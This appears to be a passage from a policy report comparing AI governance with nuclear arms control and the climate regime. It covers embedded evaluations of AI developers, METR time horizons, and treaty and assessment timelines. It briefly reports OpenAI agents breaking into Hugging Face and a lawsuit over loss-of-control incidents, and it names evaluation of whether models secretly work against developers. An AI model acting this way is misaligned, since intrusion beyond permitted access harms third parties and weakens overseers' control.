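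Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and acknowledged that no settled way to fund independent evaluation exists. Accenture advises businesses on adopting AI and formed a commercial partnership with Anthropic in 2025. These ties seem to conflict with the forum's condition on other business.

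On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the evaluators are well chosen and the work is valuable, but finds the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI linked the scheme to its White House commitments and did not mention the September pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the evaluators' staff and choose which employees they meet. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements confirm several of these limits.

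| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrow reviews of biological risks | Needs permission to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
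| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training, and its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with access only to approved material and staff |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Two companies made nearly the same promise in the same month and delivered different things, because each wrote its own terms. A study of pollution audits by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) suggests that this matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the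 legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Lee and Hedlin want a similar arrangement for AI, in which an industry body or a government agency would choose and pay the auditors.

The accord that Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September leaves that choice to the companies. Each is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. It also does not specify what an auditor must test. On 3 December the companies agreed with officials to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They aim to hold the first board committee meetings by 31 January 2027,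 according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates make it easier to see whether a company has acted, but knowing that it has hired an auditor reveals little about what the auditor may examine.

Anthropic's postponed training run shows how hard it is to verify restraint. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. The best outside assurance is that Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its November stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk under securities law. The company also plans to wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research on more capable models. Safety research is exempt, so Anthropic must decide which of its projects qualify. Amodei wants a law to require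 a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### Parties, state projects or regulated firms

One way to address the mismatch between states and companies is to let companies join an agreement directly. In the International Labour Organization, delegates of employers and workers vote on labour treaties alongside governments, although only states ratify them. Mining companies go further and sign contracts with the International Seabed Authority to explore the ocean floor beyond national waters, but each needs a state to sponsor it and be responsible for supervising it. The Authority has some power over these companies because it controls the right to mine. No international body controls anything that an AI company needs, so an AI company that broke its promise would lose only its reputation. InfoCom reports that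 Amodei argues that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

Companies that help negotiate rules can also shape them in their own favour. OpenAI published a complete blueprint for federal regulation of frontier AI in June 2026 (Khan, 2026). In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that leading developers met officials at the White House in August about rules for frontier models, and that the government has kept those rules private, which has annoyed smaller laboratories. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that Amodei should help set the pace of an industry his company currently leads. A commercial motive does not make a proposal wrong, and the chemical companies had one too. But states negotiated the chemical convention and published its text, so outsiders could judge what the industry had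 gained.

Governments could instead develop frontier AI themselves. The United States did something similar with nuclear material from 1946 to 1964, when the government owned all the fissile material in the country and private power stations had to lease their fuel. State ownership would let the governments that sign treaties make the decisions about AI, and it would end the commercial race within each country. It would also be expensive. Investors expected Anthropic's listing alone to value the company at more than $2 trillion, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Governments are also poor regulators of their own projects. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. Foreign inspectors would find it harder to enter a secret government laboratory than a commercial data centre, for the reasons Coe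 and Vaynman give, and whoever controlled the government would control the models.

The chemical convention suggests a third course, in which states sign and each makes the rules binding on its own companies. This suits AI in one respect, because nearly all frontier developers are in two countries. Inspectors would have perhaps a dozen companies to watch instead of thousands of plants, so they could stay permanently, as the Soviet inspectors did in Utah. They would still need something specific to look for. Lee and Hedlin describe a first attempt in China, a scheme drafted by the developer Z.ai and Concordia AI. Under it, developers could publish "green" models freely, release "yellow" ones in stages or keep their weights private, and hold back "red" ones for review. The chemical schedules are similar, but they list substances that any laboratory can identify.

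Neither government has the necessary law yet, though existing American laws cover some misconduct. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several developers. California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general regards as evidence of a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Chinese officials have visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But Lee and Hedlin note that several Chinese agencies share oversight, and that many of the best technical experts work at private institutes with no authority to demand access.

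A company might also move to a country outside the agreement. In 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries held seabed contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, applied for an American permit instead, because the United States has never joined the seabed regime. The chemical convention discourages such moves by restricting trade with non-members. The two governments could similarly refuse to supply advanced chips to any country that shelters an unregulated AI developer. The United States already has the export controls to do this, but it uses them mainly against China, whose cooperation the agreement would need.

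## The speed of assessment and negotiation against the speed of AI

Governments that wanted to bind their AI companies by treaty, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention bind theirs, would need time to agree on the evidence and then on the rules, while companies kept training new models. The dates for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the main treaties are on record, so their pace can be compared with that of AI.

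### Assessments

The IPCC finished its first assessment 21 months after its founding. Every later one has taken longer than the one before.

| IPCC assessment | Final report | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| First | August 1990 | 1.8 (since the IPCC's founding) |
| Second | December 1995 | 5.3 |
| Third | September 2001 | 5.8 |
| Fourth | November 2007 | 6.2 |
| Fifth | November 2014 | 7.0 |
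| Sixth | March 2023 | 8.4 |
| Seventh | Planned for late 2029 | About 6.7 |

The pandemic delayed the sixth assessment, but its authors also had far more to read. Al Khourdajie (2025) reports in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* that the studies cited in the first assessment equalled 60 per cent of the climate studies in a leading database, and those cited in the sixth about 15 per cent. One of the sixth assessment's main reports runs to more than 3,000 pages. Software can now search and sort papers much faster than people, but Al Khourdajie finds that it cannot yet judge the quality of a study or weigh conflicting results.

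The seventh assessment has instead stalled because governments disagree about when to publish its three main reports. Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029* reported that governments decided in January 2024 to publish the final synthesis by late 2029. They left the dates of the three main reports for later and have since failed to set them at six meetings in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many European, Latin American and small island states want all three published before the Paris Agreement's next global stocktake ends in November 2028. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and others want the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to come out afterwards.

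At the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa, delegates narrowed the choice to four timetables, listed in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). The fastest would deliver the last of the three reports in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029, a difference of ten months that governments have argued about for nearly three years. Even the fastest timetable would complete only the report on physical science before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028.

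The countries asking for more time have a serious argument. IPCC authors work unpaid, and scientists in poorer countries often need longer to publish research that the reports could cite. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, says in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". But governments that oppose faster emissions cuts would also benefit if the stocktake lacked new findings, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. Zambia thought the reports could be ready in time if the panel avoided overlapping reviews and gave developing countries more support, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026).

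The Addis Ababa meeting also failed to agree on a budget. AFP's *Scientists urge end to impasse over UN climate reports* (2026) notes that November's climate summit in Turkey did not settle the timetable either, so the IPCC reconvened online from 1 to 3 December. On 4 December, dpa-AFX's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* (2026) reported that the panel could continue its work for now but the dispute over the reports was unresolved. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that governments needed to decide by the end of 2026 for the reports to appear in 2028.

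### Treaties

The periods in the next table start with formal talks, or with the first draft for the NPT. Including earlier diplomacy would make several of them longer.

| Agreement | Talks began | Text adopted or signed | In force | Years to agree the text | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 12.8 | 17.1 |
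| Climate framework convention | February 1991 | May 1992 | March 1994 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

New START was the quickest, at about a year from the first talks to signature. It had only two parties, and they had spent 15 years carrying out START, so they already had definitions, databases and trained inspectors. START's expiry in December 2009 gave them a deadline, and the cuts were modest. The climate framework convention was the next quickest because it set no binding limits on emissions. Negotiators can move faster still when they build on earlier talks. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks in July 1963,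 after nearly five years of unsuccessful talks on a ban covering all tests.

Ratification can take longer than negotiation. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only once industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions had ratified it. After the United States refused to join, the others had to wait for Russia, which ratified in late 2004. The Paris Agreement took effect less than 11 months after its adoption, partly because governments hurried to finish before the American election of November 2016. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would need only two ratifications, but US ratification would normally require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

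An AI agreement would resemble New START in having few parties, but it would have no earlier treaty to build on. Its negotiators would have to define a training run and devise inspections, whereas the Americans and Russians had mostly done the equivalent work for nuclear weapons before 2009.

### How fast AI changes

METR, one of the groups now evaluating Anthropic from inside, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a system can complete. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each takes a skilled person. They then run an AI agent on every task several times and fit a curve to the results, because agents usually fail more often on longer tasks. If an agent completes a task that takes a person *t* hours with probability *p*, the curve has the form

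ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*h*/*t*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is one half, so METR calls *h* the model's 50 per cent time horizon. With *b* at 0.6, for example, a model with a horizon of 16 hours would complete 92 per cent of one-hour tasks and 23 per cent of 64-hour tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August 2025, and METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in the spring of 2026. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, in January 2026, found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to a fifth. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have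 since estimated a doubling time of about four months.

METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. It has few tasks that long, and a model that succeeds at nearly every task fails too rarely for METR to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to one half. Shorter horizons are also an incomplete measure, because METR's tasks have clear goals that a computer can often score, unlike much professional work. A long horizon in software does not show how dangerous a model is.

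If the horizon started at 16 hours and doubled every seven months, it would grow about 1,200-fold over a six-year IPCC cycle, reaching tasks that would take one person about ten years. If it doubled every four months, it would grow about 260,000-fold, reaching tasks that would take one person about two thousand years. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, because developers could run short of chips or money, or AI could speed up the research that improves it. Nobody knows how to test a system on a task that would take two thousand years.

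### Findings that outlast the models

An assessment can remain useful after its subject has changed. The IPCC's 1990 finding that human emissions would warm the planet still holds, although every climate model then in use has been replaced. An AI panel could also reach lasting conclusions, because some facts about AI do not depend on which model is best.

| Finding about AI | How soon it is likely to change | Reason |
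|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall published model weights | Hardly at all | Anyone can copy a file |
| Failing a test does not prove that a model lacks an ability | Slowly | Better instructions or tools may bring the ability out later |
| Skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders | Slowly | Both need to find the same flaws |
| How AI affects employment | Over years | Firms adopt AI gradually, and statistics take time |
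| How much compute a given ability requires | Within months | Algorithms improve |
| What the best models can do without help | Within months | Developers release new models |
| Whether a particular safeguard works | Within weeks or months | Attackers find ways round it, and developers repair it |

The UN panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, warned that AI models become harder to monitor and control as they grow more autonomous, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack supported the warning, but it also made the report out of date on what agents had done outside a laboratory.

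The durable findings explain why governments might need limits, but where to set those limits depends mostly on findings that change within months. Climate negotiators had less of this problem because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet about as much as it did in 1990, so new research does not make an emissions target obsolete. An IPCC-like body working at the IPCC's pace could therefore support an AI framework convention much better than it could support a specific limit.

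### Faster reports

The two AI assessments already work much faster than the IPCC. The UN General Assembly appointed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, and the panel's preliminary report followed within five months. The panel plans its next annual report for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027 and intends to write thematic briefs on fast-moving subjects in between. The International AI Safety Report has come out yearly since January 2025, with two short updates in October and November 2025.

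At a doubling time of four months, the horizon grows eightfold between yearly reports and nearly threefold in six months. To be cited in the IPCC's 2021 report on physical science, a study had to be accepted by a journal by the end of January, six months before the report was published. A gap that long would cancel much of the gain from writing reports faster. The AI assessments avoid part of this delay by including work that has not been peer-reviewed.

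Producing assessments quickly reduces their legitimacy. No government approves the text of either AI assessment, and a brief written in a few weeks leaves reviewers little time. Kimutai's objection applies here too, since scientists at small universities are the least able to respond at short notice. As a compromise, governments could approve the durable findings sentence by sentence every few years and let scientists update the measurements on their own authority. Governments would then find it harder to disown the reasons for a limit, though they could still dispute the latest test scores.

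### Rules that can change without a new treaty

Producing a report faster does not change anyone's obligations. Some treaties use a technical annex for details that are likely to change, and the parties can amend it without ratifying the treaty again. Members of the ozone treaty can vote to tighten existing controls. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a change to the lists of chemicals is approved if no member objects within 90 days of receiving a favourable recommendation. It normally takes effect after another 180 days, so even an undisputed change takes most of a year.

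Members first changed the lists after the attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 with a Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents that October. Russia objected, so the decision went to the members' annual conference in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. The procedure took 20 months, about as long as negotiating New START and bringing it into force. At the International Maritime Organization, governments must circulate substantial changes to proposed emissions rules for six months before adopting them. UA.News' *IMO chief warns shipping fees could be delayed until 2029* reports that this could help delay charges for ships' emissions.

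Two governments can use a standing commission to settle questions about an agreement. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission, which met privately at least twice a year to settle questions about their arms agreements. When the Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view, the United States made the shelters smaller. New START had a similar body, which could agree on practical improvements that did not alter the parties' basic rights and duties. It last met in October 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine. A commission on AI could meet monthly and redefine what counts as a training run as techniques change, but it would be just as vulnerable to disputes over other issues.

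Negotiators can also decide in advance what will happen when circumstances change. The naval treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but raised the limit to 16 if Japan or Italy had not joined by April 1937. Japan refused, and the higher limit applied without further talks. An AI agreement could use a similar trigger to tighten limits instead. If a model passed a common test of cyberattack skills, for example, both countries could have to pause larger training runs for 90 days. Someone would have to declare that a model had passed, which could cause delay. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm that Astra had reached its Critical level after first saying that it might have.

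An expiry date can force governments to revisit a limit, but it can also leave them without one. The SALT agreement on launchers expired in 1977, and both superpowers kept observing it while they negotiated its successor. New START expired in 2026 with no negotiation under way. For AI, a short-term agreement would be safer if its limits stayed in force until the parties replaced them.

### What slower AI development would change

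Amodei and others have called for slower development partly to give institutions time to catch up. If the horizon doubled every seven months instead of four, it would grow about sevenfold over the 20 months that New START took, instead of 32-fold. A yearly report would fall behind by a factor of about three instead of eight.

The extra time would help most with technical work. Harack and colleagues, for example, think governments would need five years of work to develop checks on computation in data centres. The time would help less with disputes like the one over the IPCC's timetable, which governments had years to settle but did not. The chemical weapons talks lasted almost 13 years, although the weapons changed little. The talks sped up in the late 1980s, when Moscow accepted inspections it had long refused.

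A lasting slowdown in both countries would require an agreement, which the governments would have to reach while AI was still advancing at the present rate. They could start with a short pause on the largest training runs, which are the easiest to detect, and use that time to negotiate a more precise agreement. If the negotiations failed, developers might catch up quickly using algorithms they had improved during the pause, and the pause would then have delayed AI progress by less than its full length.

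## What arms control and the climate regime have achieved

A limit on AI is worth negotiating only if it changes what governments and companies do. Nuclear arms control and the climate regime have decades of results, but it is hard to tell which of those results the agreements caused, because researchers can only estimate what would have happened without them.

### Why kept promises are weak evidence

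States keep most of their treaty promises, and treaties seldom punish the few that do not. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, George Downs describes a "managerial school" of legal scholars who conclude from this that formal enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted the facts but rejected that conclusion in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), because states often promise little more than they would have done anyway.

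The same problem distorts comparisons between members and non-members. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 do. Over several decades, 1 per cent of the uninterested states and 30 per cent of the interested ones start a weapons programme, whether or not they join a treaty. If all the uninterested states and half of the interested ones sign, about 4 per cent of members start a programme, compared with 30 per cent of non-members. The treaty seems to cut the risk by a factor of seven, although it has had no effect.

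Selection can also make an effective treaty look ineffective. Governments tend to negotiate arms limits with their most dangerous rivals, so two rivals with a treaty may build more weapons than two friendly countries without one, even if the treaty has limited the rivals' buildup.

### Warheads since 1986

The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. Treaties account for only part of this fall of about 83 per cent. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in 1967 and had shrunk by roughly a quarter by 1986, although no treaty required it to. In late 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced in parallel that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspections. The end of the Cold War made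 those announcements possible and START easier to sign.

Defenders of arms control can reply that each side would have cut less if it could not see the other cutting. In an assurance game, inspection is valuable even to governments that already want to disarm. This explanation is plausible for the long-range missiles that START covered, but weaker for the short-range weapons, whose numbers fell fastest and which neither side could check.

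The total number of nuclear warheads still falls each year, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads that their armed forces have already retired. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon. The number available for military use rose by 141 in a year to 9,745. This was the ninth annual rise in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

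### The end of New START

New START had lost most of its functions before it expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia ended the data exchanges in 2023, though both countries said they were still observing the numerical limits. The Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, and that Trump ignored the offer. A Kremlin spokesman also dismissed an informal six-month extension, saying any extension would have to be formal.

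The American objection was mainly about China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". He also objected that New START left out Russia's short-range weapons. China refuses to join while its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

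No new limits have replaced the treaty, though the United States and Russia still notify each other of missile launches. The Shenzhen declaration promised only dialogue. *From declaration to feasibility*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that the United States, Russia and China each voluntarily limit themselves to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the figure from New START. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis notes that China would be unlikely to exceed this limit even if it loaded every launcher it has. That might lead Beijing to accept the limit, but it also makes the limit the kind of shallow promise that Downs and his co-authors described.

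New START's expiry may eventually provide evidence of what it achieved. If the United States and Russia now load stored warheads onto their missiles, the treaty was probably restraining them, although an American increase could also be a response to China, which New START never covered. If neither side adds warheads, defenders of the treaty can argue that the restraint it encouraged has lasted, but critics can reply that neither side wanted more warheads anyway.

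### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. Today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

The gap between Kennedy's fear and the outcome does not measure the NPT's effect, because he was warning of a possibility and many of the countries that could have built a bomb had other reasons not to. West Germany and Japan had American protection. Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end weapons projects in the 1970s, partly by threatening to withdraw that protection or nuclear supplies. The treaty may still have made such pressure easier by giving the United States a common rule to invoke against its own allies.

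*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, by the American think tank CSIS, sets out the case for the treaty. Only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first 50 years, and no country produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. CSIS takes two explanations from the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who argue that the treaty gives states more to lose by cheating because it reduces uncertainty about other states' behaviour, and that domestic politics helps to keep governments to their commitments.

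In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tested the NPT's effect using a method meant to account for the possibility that states with little interest in nuclear weapons are more likely to join. They estimated how inclined each state was to join treaties from its record of joining others, then compared NPT members with non-members that had a similar inclination. They found that members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

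Their correction is only as good as its measure of inclination, and a government that signs many treaties may still want a bomb. The order of events can also mislead, since some states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after they had lost interest in nuclear weapons. South Africa's government decided to dismantle its bombs before it joined in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil had ended their nuclear rivalry before they joined later in the decade.

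CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists 13 quantitative studies of the treaty, whose results differ, and examines whether anyone can identify the effect at all. There is good reason to doubt it, because nearly every state is now a member and three of the few that never joined, India, Israel and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons. That leaves researchers almost no non-members without nuclear weapons to compare with members. The treaty may also have given non-members less reason to build a bomb by reassuring them that their neighbours were not building one, and a comparison between members and non-members would miss this benefit.

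### The members that cheated

Five members are known to have run secret nuclear projects that broke their commitments in serious ways.

| Member | What it hid | How the activity came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Several attempts to enrich uranium | Inspections after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| North Korea | Plutonium it had not declared | IAEA analysis of samples in 1992 | It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
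| Libya | Enrichment equipment and a weapon design bought from smugglers | Western intelligence on the smugglers | It gave up the programme in 2003 |
| Syria | A reactor suited to making plutonium | Israeli intelligence | Israel bombed the reactor in 2007 |
| Iran | Enrichment plants | Exiles exposed one in 2002, and Western governments another in 2009 | A deal in 2015, then Israeli and American attacks in 2025 |

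Inspectors made the discovery on their own only in North Korea, where the samples did not match the government's account. In Iraq, they regularly visited the country's main nuclear centre while scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings at the same site. The IAEA later responded to that failure by seeking wider access through the Additional Protocol.

Detecting violations did not always lead to enforcement. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, but China opposed sanctions, and a 1994 deal with Washington froze the country's plutonium production for only eight years. After the IAEA reported Syria to the council in 2011, it took no action.

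Iran is the hardest case to classify. The 2015 agreement worked while it lasted. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and accepted close inspection, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the limits. The United States left the agreement in 2018 while Iran was still complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, and inspectors could no longer account for the material.

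Supporters of the treaty can point out that only one of the five obtained a bomb, and that North Korea's first test came almost 21 years after it joined the NPT. Critics can answer that war, bombing or the threat of them did much to stop the other four. Force may also have made matters worse. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 turned Iraq's hesitant programme into a secret and more determined one.

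The nuclear powers' promise to negotiate towards disarmament has fared poorly. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review progress, but the 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without an agreed final document. In 2022 Russia blocked the text over passages about the Ukrainian nuclear power station its troops had occupied.

### Emissions since 1990

Governments signed the climate convention in 1992, and emissions have since risen by more than half. The UN Environment Programme's Emissions Gap Report, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the 2025 total at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as in 2024. This unit counts other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while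 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

Emissions growth has slowed, however, from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since. If emissions had kept growing at the earlier rate, they would have been about 9 per cent, or roughly 5 billion tonnes, higher in 2025. This is a generous upper estimate of the Paris Agreement's effect so far, because China's economy was already slowing when governments adopted the agreement, and solar panels were already becoming much cheaper, partly thanks to years of German and Chinese subsidies.

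Forecasts of warming have also fallen. In 2015 scientists thought the world could warm by as much as 5°C, according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, but that was the top of the range and is not comparable with today's central estimates. The Environment Programme's comparison starts from 3 to 3.5°C in 2015. The programme has credited the Paris Agreement with a key role in the decline, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

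| Emissions Gap Report | Warming by 2100 under current policies | Warming by 2100 if governments fulfil their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Year-to-year changes in these figures don't reliably show what governments have done. *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, attributes 0.1°C of that year's improvement to new methods. The 2026 outlook is worse because the United States left the Paris Agreement and researchers revised past emissions upwards, as a report co-author explained in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

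The American departure also made the regime look more successful by one measure. The gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies will deliver seemed to narrow in 2026, but Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains that this was largely because the Environment Programme had removed the American pledge from its calculations.

The pledges would not be enough even if governments kept them. The Environment Programme now considers it impossible to keep warming from exceeding 1.6°C. In its most favourable scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. This would require global emissions to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but the latest pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent.

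### What Kyoto changed

The Kyoto Protocol is easier to study than the Paris Agreement because only some countries had targets. In *The Kyoto Protocol* (2019), the economist Nada Maamoun estimated what the emissions of countries with targets would have been without the treaty, based on countries without targets whose emissions had moved with theirs before it. Comparing this estimate with actual emissions, she found that the treaty had cut participating countries' emissions by about 7 per cent.

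Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler had applied a similar method to individual countries in 2017 and found very little evidence of any effect. The disagreement is partly about whether any group of countries without targets can serve as a comparison for Europe and Japan. In 2012, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr also found that Kyoto reduced domestic emissions by about 7 per cent, but the carbon footprints of the countries concerned, which include emissions from making imported goods, did not change. They argued that some of the emissions had moved abroad.

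Even Maamoun's estimate implies a small effect on the climate. If countries with targets produced about a quarter of the world's emissions, a 7 per cent cut in their emissions lowered the global total by less than 2 per cent, or about one year's growth in emissions at the time.

Igor Shishlov and two colleagues found in 2016, however, that all 36 countries that took full part in Kyoto's first period met their targets, nine of them with credits from elsewhere. Together the countries beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. Most of that margin came from Russia, Ukraine and other former communist countries, whose industries had collapsed after 1990, the base year, so they could meet their targets without doing anything. Negotiators called this surplus "hot air".

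### The climate regime at the end of 2026

In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the framework convention and the IPCC. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after the UN receives formal notice, and no country has left before. Only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wanted to return to the agreement would have to rejoin the convention too.

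November's climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, ended two days late without an overall agreement. Governments could not agree on whether to repeat their 2023 commitment to move away from fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that they adopted decisions on 36 other items, including carbon markets and a fund for adapting to climate change. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) quotes an Indian research group as saying that the talks on cutting emissions ended without a decision after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected.

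The failure in Antalya left the Paris Agreement and its pledges in force. A system of national pledges can continue without an annual consensus because each government sets its own policy, but this also allows a large emitter to do nothing and remain a member. New START's limits, by contrast, ended the day the treaty expired.

### Which treaties work

For *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and more than 20 colleagues gathered 224 studies of treaties of all kinds and combined the results of the 82 they judged to be of higher quality. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Agreements on security, the environment and human rights mostly did not.

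They then compared treaty design features that negotiators can choose. Only enforcement had the potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. This finding supports Downs and his co-authors against the managerial school. It also fits the ozone treaty, a clear environmental success that penalises non-members through trade.

Selection affects this finding too, because states may agree to enforcement only where they already intend to comply. The effects of trade treaties are also easier to measure, because researchers can count imports between many pairs of countries every year. There has never been a nuclear war, so an average across treaties may miss what arms control does best. Hoffman and colleagues also found that effective treaties worked mainly through norms and socialisation rather than slow legal processes. Enforcement may therefore help partly by persuading governments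 that others will take the rule seriously.

### Two readings for AI

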